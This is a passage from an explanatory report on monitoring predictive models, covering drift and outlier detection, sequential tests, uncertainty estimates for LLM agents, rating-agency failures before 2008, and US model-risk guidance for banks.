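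An owner can instead limit the expected share of flags that are wrong, called the false discovery rate. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values of all m cases from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the tolerated rate, and flags the first k cases. With q at 10%, flagging eight of 10,000 cases requires the eighth-smallest p-value to be 0.00008 or less. No p-value can be below 0.001 with 999 reference cases, so the owner would need at least 12,499 reference cases.

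All the p-values depend on the same reference set, which could have undermined the procedure. Bates, Candès and colleagues proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that it still works on average. But results for a single batch can be worse than the average, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) criticizes existing methods for mostly controlling only the average.

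The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets an owner might have collected. With any one set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 50 to 170 false alarms in 10,000 cases. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of owners, such as 95%, but using them means missing more unfamiliar cases.

Reference sets also become outdated. If lending standards have loosened since the owner collected the cases, ordinary loans will look unfamiliar and trigger so many flags that reviewers may stop reading them.

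### Comparing whole batches

Some changes show up in the mix of cases but not in any single case. Rajan and colleagues recorded a rise in low-documentation loans from about 25% of subprime lending in 1997 to about 45% in 2006. None of those loans was unfamiliar, since a quarter of the older ones were also low-documentation.

A two-sample test compares a batch of recent cases with a batch of reference cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between them:

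D = max over x of |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

F(x) is the share of a batch with a value of x or less. With n reference cases and m new ones, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)). For a yes-or-no field such as low documentation, D is the difference between the two batches' shares. With 200 loans from each of the two years, D is 0.20 and the limit is 0.136, so 400 loans are enough to detect the change.

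Combining the individual p-values instead of running this test can cause too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same reference set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a common way of combining them, gives false alarms 20.5% of the time rather than the intended 5% when the batch is three times as large as the reference set and both are large.

Batch tests can miss slow changes. If the share of low-documentation loans rose steadily, it grew by about 2.2 percentage points a year. An owner who compares 2,000 loans from each year with 2,000 from the year before gets an alarm only when the share changes by more than 4.3 points, so the share may almost double without an alarm. Comparing each year's loans with one fixed reference batch from the model's development data solves this.

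Very large batches have the opposite problem. Comparing a million loans with another million gives a limit of 0.19 points, so the test will flag unimportant changes. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it matters to the model. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) gives an example in which the same shift had opposite results for two classifiers built from different views of the same data. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) addresses the resulting false alarms by adding a second stage. When the inputs raise an alarm, the method requests the true outcomes of some cases and uses them to confirm or dismiss it.

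### Disagreement between models

If several models give different answers to the same case, the data probably did not settle the question. Suppose two models predict a default probability for a loan. The usual measure of their disagreement is

disagreement = H(average of p₁ and p₂) − average of H(p₁) and H(p₂)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, which is largest at p = 0.5. If both models say 25%, the disagreement is zero. If one says 5% and the other 45%, the average is still 25%, but the disagreement is 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17 bits. The first loan is risky in a way that both models agree on. For the second, at least one of them is badly wrong.

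This detector fails when all the models lack the same kind of data. Ten models of loan default, built on American loans from 1995 to 2004, would probably have agreed closely about a borrower who needed to refinance, since none of their data included a nationwide fall in house prices. More data can also make detection worse. Li and colleagues trained a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks with a method that represents many plausible models at once. As they added training images of those three classes, the plausible models converged and the classifier became worse at spotting unfamiliar images.

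### Whether detectors answer the right question

These failures support a broader argument by Li and colleagues that most detectors measure something close to, but different from, what their users want to know, which is whether a case comes from a different source. A distance-based detector measures whether the case has unusual features, and a detector based on a classifier's confidence measures whether the classifier can choose between the labels it knows. Both kinds can therefore flag a case from the familiar source or miss one from a different source.

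A mortgage model's confidence doesn't show whether it has data on similar loans. When a borrower with a long-standing type of loan has a 50% chance of default, the model is as uncertain as it can be, although the modelers may have thousands of similar cases. For a newly invented type of loan to a borrower with an excellent credit score, the model may confidently predict a 1% chance of default with no evidence behind it.

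Li and colleagues found that image classifiers made both errors. The classifiers were uncertain about photographs containing several objects, even though these came from the familiar collection. With a threshold that passed 95% of familiar images, 14 image models also passed more than 60% of new images on average. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96.3% of the time on its own kind of text. With the threshold set the same way, more than 90% of examples from two other text collections passed.

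Estimating how common a case is, p(x), doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a case is new depends on the ratio p(x | new) / p(x), and estimating the numerator requires some idea of what new cases look like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, one for familiar cases centered on 0 and one for new cases centered on 2. A detector with a perfect estimate of p(x) flags values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A detector that flags only high values reaches 0.92, but building it requires knowing in advance that new cases tend to have high values.

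One proposed fix is to add an "anything else" class and train the model on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognized bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice. Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Even with an image model trained on internet-scale data, any detector using the model's features would still have more than 5% error.

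The argument is convincing against general-purpose detectors, though most of the evidence comes from image classification. It is weaker against a detector built for one business, because its designer, unlike the designer of a general detector, has some idea of what new cases will look like. Someone who runs a mortgage model can name the likely kinds of novelty in advance, such as new loan types, looser documentation and falling prices, and choose features that respond to them.

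Li and colleagues point out that people often want a model to keep working when its inputs change a little, rather than flag the change. When the researchers trained an image classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar pictures, its accuracy on mildly altered familiar ones fell by more than 10%.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every change

The most important limit on every detector described so far, however good its features, is that it cannot detect a change in how cases turn out if the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose the same kinds of cases keep arriving in the same proportions but start to have different outcomes, so the model's relation between inputs and outcomes no longer holds. In the notation for distribution shift, P(x) stays the same while P(y|x) changes.

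Let a detector receive n cases and raise an alarm with probability a(x₁, …, xₙ). It can use any calculation and any amount of past data. In either world, its overall chance of raising an alarm is

Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ) × a(x₁, …, xₙ)

where the sum covers every possible batch of inputs. The outcomes y do not appear in this expression, and P(x₁, …, xₙ) is the same in both worlds. So the chance of an alarm is the same too. A detector that gives a false alarm 1% of the time in world A will catch the change in world B 1% of the time, no better than a random number generator.

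If the inputs also change slightly, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two worlds assign to any set of input batches. With a δ of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, no detector catches the change more than 6% of the time.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states that, for models that rank stocks, combining the model's error predictions for individual stocks cannot reveal a change that affects only the relation between inputs and returns. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in two domains where researchers changed the outcomes but not the inputs, and every monitoring measure moved by exactly zero in every time window.

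A mortgage model could face either of two worlds that begin in January 2006 with the same loan tapes. In one, house prices keep rising for two years and struggling borrowers refinance. In the other, prices fall and those borrowers default. No program can distinguish the two worlds from the tapes alone.

Rajan and colleagues' re-estimated model underpredicted defaults on the 2006 loans by 15 percentage points. The error would have been about 9 points smaller if the model had been given later house prices. A detector could not have found that part of the error, though an analyst could have asked what would happen to the pool if prices fell.

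A detector with house prices as an input could have raised an alarm once price growth, which slowed during 2006, left the range in the data. But such an alarm shows only that the model is outside its scope, not what the new default rate is.

### Sequential tests once outcomes arrive

Outcome data remove the limit because outcomes differ between the two worlds. The simplest check compares predicted and actual defaults every month, but repeating it makes a false alarm more likely. With 24 independent monthly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%.

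A sequential test lets the owner look as often as they like. It works like a bet against the model. The owner starts with W = 1 and updates it after each loan:

- after a default, multiply W by q / p
- after a loan that does not default, multiply W by (1 − q) / (1 − p)

Here p is the default rate the model predicts and q is the higher rate the owner wants to detect. If the model is right, the expected multiplier is p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1, so the bet gains nothing on average. Ville's inequality then implies that W has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so an owner who raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the model.

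The subprime loans of 2004 defaulted at a rate of 13.9%, while Rajan and colleagues' model predicted about 6%. With p = 6% and q = 12%, log W grows by about 0.04 per loan at the actual default rate, so it takes about 76 loans to reach the required log 20, or 3.0. Lenders made far more loans than that in a day, but the outcomes took two years to arrive, and by then lenders had issued two more years of loans.

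Partial outcomes arrive sooner. If the model implies that 1% of borrowers will miss two payments in the first six months, and 2% do, the same test needs about 770 loans. The pool that Moody's showed the New York Times had 2,393 loans. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* proposes the same remedy for stock models, with returns over part of the forecast period. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) uses changes in the inputs as an early warning before the outcomes are known.

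The bet assumes that each loan is separate evidence. When a factory closes and five local borrowers default in a row, W rises 32-fold and triggers an alarm, although the model may be right about the country as a whole. The owner can reduce the problem by betting on monthly totals and allowing for correlation, which makes the test slower.

The test also needs outcomes that happen often enough to count. Aaa defaults are so rare that an owner who waits for them will learn of the error only when investors do, so it makes more sense to monitor the underlying loans. The organization also has to make someone responsible for acting on the alarm.

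### Predicting failure in agents

Researchers studying agents have mostly tried to estimate whether a run, meaning one attempt at a task, will fail. This differs from detecting a new case, because an agent can fail at something familiar or succeed at something new. A good failure estimate would still help the fund decide which of its agent's proposals to check.

Researchers use three kinds of signal to detect unfamiliar cases. The first is the probability of the language model's output, calculated from the probability it assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The second is the agent's own statement of its confidence as a number. The third is how well the answers agree when the task is repeated. Repeating the task multiplies the computation and is dangerous if each run can place an order.

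*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested signals from the first two groups on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. It used GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 and averaged each signal over the run. The AUROC, which here is the chance that a failed run looks more uncertain than a successful one, ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

They blame the averaging in part. An agent can start out uncertain because the customer's request is vague, ask a question, and then proceed on solid ground. In their formula, the total uncertainty of a run is the uncertainty of the request plus that of every action and every reply:

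U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action) + U(reply)]

Most methods make estimates only for the agent's actions. The agent's own model is also a poor guide to how surprising a customer's reply is. Oh and colleagues compared its probabilities with those of the separate model that played the customer, and the two distributions differed markedly.

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to track how uncertainty passes from step to step. Their method, RUPA, represents a run as a graph whose edges link each step to earlier ones it depends on, such as an error message it responds to or an action it repeats. A step's score is a weighted sum of its own uncertainty and the uncertainty it inherits through the graph. The table gives the average AUROC on τ²-bench, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, and the general assistant questions of GAIA for three of the six models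 they tested. SAUP, Tracer and UProp are earlier methods designed for agents.

| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.711 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.566 | 0.596 | 0.712 |
| SAUP | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.761 |
| Tracer | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.743 |
| UProp | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.721 |
| RUPA | 0.656 | 0.645 | 0.780 |

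RUPA comes first in every column, but the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. Even simple entropy works better on Gemma4-26B than RUPA does on either Qwen model. An owner can't assume that a method scoring 0.78 on one agent will score similarly on another.

The timing of the check matters even more. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard research questions, most of which required long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through a run, no signal averaged above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, none reached 0.70.

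The researchers trace this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, 87% of runs included at least one abandoned line of search, and agents changed direction 8.5 times per run on average. Confidence stated at step 10 may therefore refer to a search that the agent drops at step 12. The agents were also far too confident, with stated confidence averaging 77% halfway through, while 31% of the runs succeeded.

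Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, the same rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged failed. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave more correct answers than making the agent pause and reconsider midway, for a similar number of steps.

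On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where commands change files and mistakes are harder to undo, confidence at the halfway point was more useful, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 across three models. The fund's agent does both kinds of work. It can search and revise its choice freely until it places an order, so the natural place for the check is between settling on a trade and placing the order.

### How errors build up across steps

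If an agent has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 50 steps without one only 0.98⁵⁰ = 36% of the time. The steps are seldom independent, though. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the probability that two steps both succeed as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

When the two probabilities are equal, this is the formula for two bonds defaulting together, with success in place of default. In their example, one fair coin decides both steps. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% at each step is right. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true figure is 50% if both steps need heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. An agent can therefore be perfectly calibrated at every step, meaning its stated confidence matches how often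 it is right, and the product of those confidences can still be wrong for the whole run.

This was measured on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores in up to 50 steps. A step counted as correct if it did not lengthen an expert program's remaining plan. Multiplying Qwen3.5-9B's success rates for the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of its runs completed those steps without an error, because runs that started well tended to continue well.

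Overconfidence in the agent's stated confidences is another source of error, and multiplying them makes it worse. In a separate test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence at the individual steps caused most of the error in the product.

The ALFWorld results also show how runs fail. In runs with an identifiable first error, the error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. The agents' stated confidence in that action averaged 86% and 84%, respectively. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but only 10% and 8% of the runs succeeded, because the repairs had used up the available steps.

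Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with a rule that uses only the number of steps so far. On ALFWorld, the rule ranked runs much better, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for the two small models tested, against 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' own forecasts of success. An AUROC of 0.29 means that more confident runs were more likely to fail. When the researchers tried the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on short factual questions, its confidence ranked runs better than the step count did, but the model was overconfident at every step. An owner can run this comparison with little effort, and a confidence signal that ranks runs no better than a step count isn't worth using.

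Agents need less staff time for review when their confidence separates good runs from bad ones more reliably. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of hospital records and sent the low-confidence results to a clinician. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach a target of 76% for the agent and clinician together, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

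None of these agent benchmarks includes a trade, let alone a financial instrument newer than the model. The fund would have to build its own test. For example, it could give the agent 50 securities of types that existed before January 2026 and 50 of types that appeared later, then check whether the agent's confidence is lower on the newer ones. With samples of that size, confidence unrelated to novelty could still produce an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 by chance, so a score of 0.60 would not justify relying on the agent's confidence to detect novelty.

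## Independent validation and monitoring after release

An alarm from a detector or a sequential test helps only if someone is responsible for responding to it and has the power to correct the model, stop its use, or review decisions it has already influenced. The rating agencies had staff who monitored old ratings. By early 2004, S&P's mortgage analysts had evidence that their model was too lenient on some loans, but mass downgrades did not begin until July 2007.

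### What the SEC's examiners found

Shortly before the crisis, Congress gave the SEC authority to examine rating agencies. About 40 of its staff then spent ten months examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch. They read hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records and emails about subprime RMBS and CDOs, dating from January 2004 onward. The SEC published a summary of their findings on July 8, 2008.

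According to an SEC press release (2008), none of the three agencies had specific, comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. They did not always record why they had departed from their models, why a committee had reached its decision, or who had taken part. Their monitoring of existing ratings appeared weaker than their work on new ones, and the quality of their internal audits varied a lot.

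A rating is harder to check later if the committee didn't explain why it departed from the model. Suppose a model requires 8% credit support for a BBB tranche and the committee accepts 6%. The committee may have had good evidence about the lender, or it may have given in to the arranger. If nobody recorded the reason, an analyst who reviews the deal a year later can't tell whether it still holds, and nobody can add up such adjustments across deals to see whether they mostly favored the arrangers.

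The published findings are limited as evidence because they refer to "some" agencies without naming them, and the summary of each finding is milder than the text around it. For example, the list of findings says that the agencies could document their procedures better, while the introduction to the same press release says that no agency had comprehensive ones.

Cox (2008), who chaired the SEC, put most of the blame on workload in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Release of Examination Report*. He said that the number and complexity of deals had grown so fast that overburdened rating agency staff sometimes deviated from their own models and procedures. But the agencies decided how many people to hire. Raiter reports that revenue in S&P's mortgage group grew tenfold between 1995 and 2005, while the number of ratings grew five- or sixfold and staffing did not keep up. By those figures,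 S&P was earning nearly twice as much per rating by 2005, so it could have afforded more analysts.

Several managing directors at S&P asked its chief criteria officer for structured finance how many ratings an analyst could handle in a month without a loss of quality. They hoped an official number would force senior management to hire, but they never received an answer.

The shortage was particularly damaging because the same analysts had to rate new deals and keep the rating criteria up to date. New deals had clients and closing dates, and near the end of the month the documents often arrived in the middle of the night for a closing the same day. Work on the criteria had no deadline, so the deals took priority.

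### Why S&P left old ratings alone

S&P had a separate surveillance group to monitor the bonds it had rated. Raiter said in his statement to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the group's manager refused to use the rating model and applied different criteria. Two nearly identical pools, one rated in 2004 and one in 2005, could therefore carry the same grade with different amounts of protection. Bankers and analysts call this practice grandfathering, and the Subcommittee's hearing exhibits include a chart on it.

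Raiter traced the resistance to upper management, which feared that re-rating old deals with each new model would make ratings much more volatile and might cost the company revenue. The first worry had some merit. Banks' capital requirements and many investors' rules depended on ratings, so a downgrade could force people to sell. Bondholders may reasonably feel cheated if their bond is downgraded because a modeler changed an equation, even though its borrowers are paying as expected.

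Leaving the old grade in place was worse for those holders, though, because it then reflected a method that S&P had abandoned. S&P could have labeled each downgrade as the result of a change in either the model or the loans. Moody's faced a similar choice when it found the bug in its CPDO model, and it also left the published ratings unchanged.

There was also a technical reason to treat old deals differently. Suppose a BBB tranche starts with 6% of the pool below it to absorb losses, and a revised model later raises the requirement to 7%. After a year, borrowers have repaid 30% of the pool early, and losses have used up 0.5%. The early repayments went to the senior holders, so the protection below the BBB tranche is 5.5% of the original pool, while the remaining pool is 69.5% of it. The protection is now 7.9% of the remaining pool, which meets the new requirement.

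A year of payments also shows which borrowers are struggling, and house prices will have moved. A surveillance analyst should use all of this, so running the original loan tape through the new model would have been crude. But none of it justifies ignoring the new model, because the analyst could have put the updated balances, house values and missed payments into the 2005 version and compared the result with the remaining protection.

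### Would re-rating have warned investors?

Raiter argues that if the surveillance group had re-rated existing deals whenever S&P changed its criteria, S&P would have downgraded some of them or put them on watch in 2005. He thinks this would "certainly" have warned investors early and tempered their demand for similar bonds. The evidence differs for the two parts of this claim.

S&P would probably have downgraded some bonds, since it raised its requirements in March 2005. But the weaknesses it admitted internally that month were in the B and BB grades of subprime pools, while the subprime tranches that went into ABS CDOs were mostly BBB. Re-rating in 2005 might therefore have lowered the ratings of the thinnest, riskiest layers and left most of what the CDO managers were buying unchanged. Early repayments, as in the example above, would have spared still more bonds.

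Anyone with S&P's files could test this by taking every subprime and Alt-A deal from 2004, updating the loan balances to mid-2005, and running the deals through both the March 2005 model and the unused equation from the 2.8 million loans. They would then count the tranches that fell short and check whether those tranches later lost more than the ones that passed. If they had not lost more, the downgrades would have been mostly noise, and management's worry about volatility would look more justified.

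It is harder to know what investors would have done. A researcher could find mortgage bonds that any agency downgraded or put on watch in 2005 and check whether their lenders then paid higher interest on their next deals than comparable lenders did. If they did not, more downgrades might not have slowed the market much. CDO managers who reviewed a deal in less than a day were unlikely to study an agency's reasons for a downgrade, but the downgrade would have changed the grade, which was the one thing they did look at.

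Raiter is probably right that re-rating would have produced a signal in 2005, but "certainly" is too strong for its effect on demand. He also had a stake in the question, since management had declined to fund his group's model. Re-rating would still have been worth doing, because existing bondholders had paid for a grade that S&P was no longer willing to give to similar new bonds.

### What US bank regulators ask for

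In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of using models. It is usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The guidance applied to banks, not rating agencies, but it dealt with most of the faults described above, and for 15 years it was the standard American reference on checking models.

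The three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the earlier text's central idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by people with the expertise to understand a model, the independence to judge it objectively, and the standing in the organization to get it changed. It also keeps the three parts of validation, which are conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The table shows how a mortgage rating group could have applied these ideas in 2005.

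| Idea | What it involves | A version for mortgage ratings in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Review by objective experts who can force a change | A reviewer outside the rating business who could stop the use of a model with known errors |
| Conceptual soundness | Examining the design, assumptions, judgments and data | Asking what the model assumed about borrowers' ability to refinance |
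| Outcomes analysis | Comparing the model's outputs with real results | Comparing predicted and actual missed payments on loans issued in 2003 and 2004, every quarter |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watching for changes in products, clients, data and markets | Tracking the share of loans with little documentation, and re-running old deals after each revision |
| Limits on use | Further analysis and controls before using a model for a new purpose | Studying how BBB tranches fail together before CDO analysts used the grade as an input |

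Raiter's group met only one of the three conditions for effective challenge. It had the expertise, but it lacked standing, since management turned down its budget requests three years running, and it was not independent, because it both built and used the model. The surveillance group was formally separate, but it had no better model of its own and declined to use the rating group's. Both groups looked at the same bonds, but neither was in a position to correct the other.

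The 2026 text puts less weight on organizational separation and ties the quality of validation to the rigor of the review. *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a note by the consulting firm Management Solutions, describes this as a more flexible approach to organizational independence. S&P's experience partly supports the change, since separation alone achieved nothing there. It also shows the risk in it, because a bank can relax the separation without adding rigor.

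Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the regulators suggest that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations and restrict or closely monitor its use. An agency facing a new kind of security could have done the same, rating a few small deals with a published warning while its staff finished the tests.

The regulators also suggest looking at models together, because several may share an assumption or data source and fail at the same time. A bank that held AAA mortgage securities and used its own default model to decide how many mortgages to keep might have relied twice on house prices not falling nationwide, without noticing.

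The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor control of models amounts to an unsafe practice. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and Moody's flawed "tranching tool" relied on that kind of arithmetic. A bank with a similar tool might conclude that nobody had to validate it, although it could also argue that the tool was part of a larger model.

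### Generative AI and agents

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or agents. The regulators explain in a footnote that these are "novel and rapidly evolving", and that a bank should rely on its own risk management to choose suitable controls for them. The regulators thus wrote down what their work did not cover, which the rating agencies had failed to do. This still leaves the newest systems, which have the shortest records, with the least guidance.

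The guidance is also difficult to apply when a bank combines old and new systems. For example, a bank's agent might read a loan application, pick out the figures, send them to a conventional default model and act on the result. The guidance covers the default model but not the language model that supplies its inputs. A validator who checks only the default model may find nothing wrong, even if the agent is sending it the applicant's income before tax instead of after tax.

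In the bulletin announcing the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised a request for information on how banks use AI, including agents. In July, the consulting firm Charles River Associates still described that request as planned in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). In September, Pape wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance, and that state attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite.

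The OCC then issued a separate document for its bank examiners on November 4, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what US law had called artificial intelligence, following a 2026 executive order. The framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, which the April guidance leaves out.

The OCC (2026) advises examiners to judge a system by what could happen if it fails and how much it can do without a person, not by its sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced language model that only helps staff write drafts. The fund's bond-trading agent would rate as riskier once it gained permission to place its own orders, even if its code stayed the same.

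Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework under which a bank may record, before deployment and after any material change, what the system is for and not for, which data and tools it can use, and when a person has to step in. The bank may also monitor average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action in advance and one who watches and can intervene, and suggests choosing between them partly by volume. If the fund's agent proposes 200 trades a day and a proper check takes two minutes, a trader needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to check them all, and one with other work to do will start approving without reading.

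Almost every suggestion in the framework is optional, and the law firm notes that it creates no new requirements for banks. It does not apply to funds that are not banks. But it directs examiners to look for change after deployment, which is where S&P's arrangements failed.

### Testing an agent on history it has read

The Federal Reserve's guidance includes out-of-time testing, in which a modeler builds a model on earlier cases and tests it on later ones, as Rajan and colleagues did with their default model. The method works because the modeler decides which loans are used to build the model.

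Someone who buys a language model does not choose its training data, which is why the fund's scope statement separated test decisions from before and after the training cut-off. When a model's training data includes the outcomes of its test cases, financial researchers call the problem look-ahead bias, or leakage. It is a long-standing problem in testing trading rules, but it used to come from mistakes in preparing the data, which a careful analyst could find and remove. It is harder to remove a fact from a trained language model.

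A fund that wants to measure the effect in its own agent must compare many old cases with few new ones. Suppose the agent had to choose the better of two bonds, and it was right in 198 of 300 decisions from before the cut-off (66%) and in 21 of 40 from after it (52.5%). The gap is 13.5 points, but with only 40 recent decisions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 30 points. The fund would need around 160 recent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. At ten decisions a month, collecting them would take 16 months. By then the vendor will probably have replaced the model, and the new model's training data may cover most of those decisions.

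Even a clear gap could have another cause, because the months after the cut-off may have been harder to predict. One way to separate the two causes is to run an older model from the same developer on the same cases, such as one with a January 2025 cut-off if the newer model's is January 2026.

| | Decisions from 2025 | Decisions from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 54% right | 53% right |
| Newer model | 64% right | 55% right |
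| Difference | 10 points | 2 points |

Neither model's training data can include the 2026 outcomes, so the newer model's 2-point lead on the 2026 decisions reflects greater skill. Only the newer model's training data could include the 2025 outcomes. If its advantage in skill was the same in both years, the other 8 points of its 2025 lead come from memorization. The comparison fails if the newer model is especially good at markets like 2025's, so it is better to repeat the comparison with several pairs of models.

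The fund can run a simpler check first. It gives the agent the names of the two bonds and the date, without filings, prices or a search tool, and asks which did better. An agent that is guessing should be right about half the time. Over 300 pairs, a score above about 56% suggests that the agent remembers some of the outcomes or has learned something general, such as which companies survived. In either case, its score on the full test is too high to trust.

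An agent's tools can also leak later information. If a test is set in March 2023 but the agent has a live search engine, it may find a 2024 article explaining why the company failed. The tester can prevent this by saving each document as it stood on the day of the decision and letting the agent search only those copies. Leakage probably also varies between bonds. The press writes far more about large companies than small ones, so an agent may do very well on old decisions about famous issuers because its model memorized the outcomes. The fund may then trust the agent most in the part of the market where the test was least informative.

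### When to test an agent again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, tools, instructions and market that was tested. Chatrath and colleagues build this into their method for approving agents. They choose the rules for human review using one set of cases, freeze them, and then check on fresh cases that the agent and its reviewers together meet the target. Their calculation assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, so the approval lapses when that stops being true. The schedule below sets out when the fund should assume that the approval has lapsed.

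| Trigger | Example | What to repeat | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New product | Convertible bonds | The full set of tests that the CPDO needed, on cases from after the training cut-off | The agent can summarize documents but not propose trades |
| New tool or permission | A different price feed, or authority to place orders | Complete runs that use the tool, including some where it returns wrong data | The old tool or the old limits stay in place |
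| New model version | The vendor replaces the language model | All tests on both versions, the memory check, and the rules for human review | The old version keeps running, or traders check every proposal in full |
| Drifting outcomes | Traders reject more proposals than usual, or losses exceed predictions | Tests on the kinds of case where results have worsened | Lower trading limits |
| An error in the method | Validators find that an earlier test was flawed | Past decisions that relied on the test | No new trades of the type affected |

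The person who applies the schedule should report to someone other than the head of trading, should be able to suspend the agent without asking permission, and should have to sign off before it restarts. Otherwise the fund's validator will have expertise but no authority, as Raiter did.

The trigger the fund will meet most often is a new version of the language model. It is also the easiest to treat as routine, because vendors present each version as an improvement. A new version may be better on average but worse at the fund's work. The rules for human review also need retesting. Suppose a trader checks every proposal for which the agent's confidence is below 90%. If the new version gives 95% where the old one gave 85%, the trader will stop seeing cases that still need checking. To detect unannounced changes, the fund can ask the agent the same fixed questions every night and investigate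 if the answers shift when no new version has been announced.

A model's test score can vary between runs even if the model has not changed. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026), an engineer's report for a software company, describes running one model ten times on the same 150 mathematics problems with the same settings. The scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%, and 22% of the pairs of runs differed by at least three points. Someone who compared one run before an update with one run after it could easily have seen a decline when the model had not become worse.

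Arnob avoided these false alarms by comparing the runs problem by problem, and the fund can do the same. This means counting only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which version is better. Suppose there are 18 such cases out of 150. If the versions are equally good, each should be right on about half of the 18. If the new version is right on 6 and wrong on 12, its score is four points lower, but a split at least that bad would happen by chance about 12% of the time. If it is right on 4 and wrong on 14, the chance is 1.5%, and the fund should keep the old version.

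The pass mark should be higher than the accuracy the fund requires. If the fund requires 90% of decisions to be right after human review and tests 100 fresh cases, a score of 91 is weak evidence that the true rate is above 90%. To be about 95% sure, the fund needs to see at least 96 correct. If the agent fails, its developers should not adjust it and retest it on the same 100 cases until it passes. S&P's committee did something close to this when it settled on one year of low spreads for the CPDO because the CPDO failed with two.

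Drifting outcomes are the hardest trigger to define in advance. Investment-grade companies rarely default, so the fund needs earlier signs. It can track how often traders reject the agent's proposals, how often they correct a fact in its reasoning, and how the prices of the bonds the agent chose move compared with similar bonds. The fund can apply the sequential test described earlier to each of these series without raising too many false alarms, provided it has written down beforehand what rate it expects. A falling rejection rate also deserves attention, since it may mean that the agent has improved or that the traders have stopped reading its proposals.

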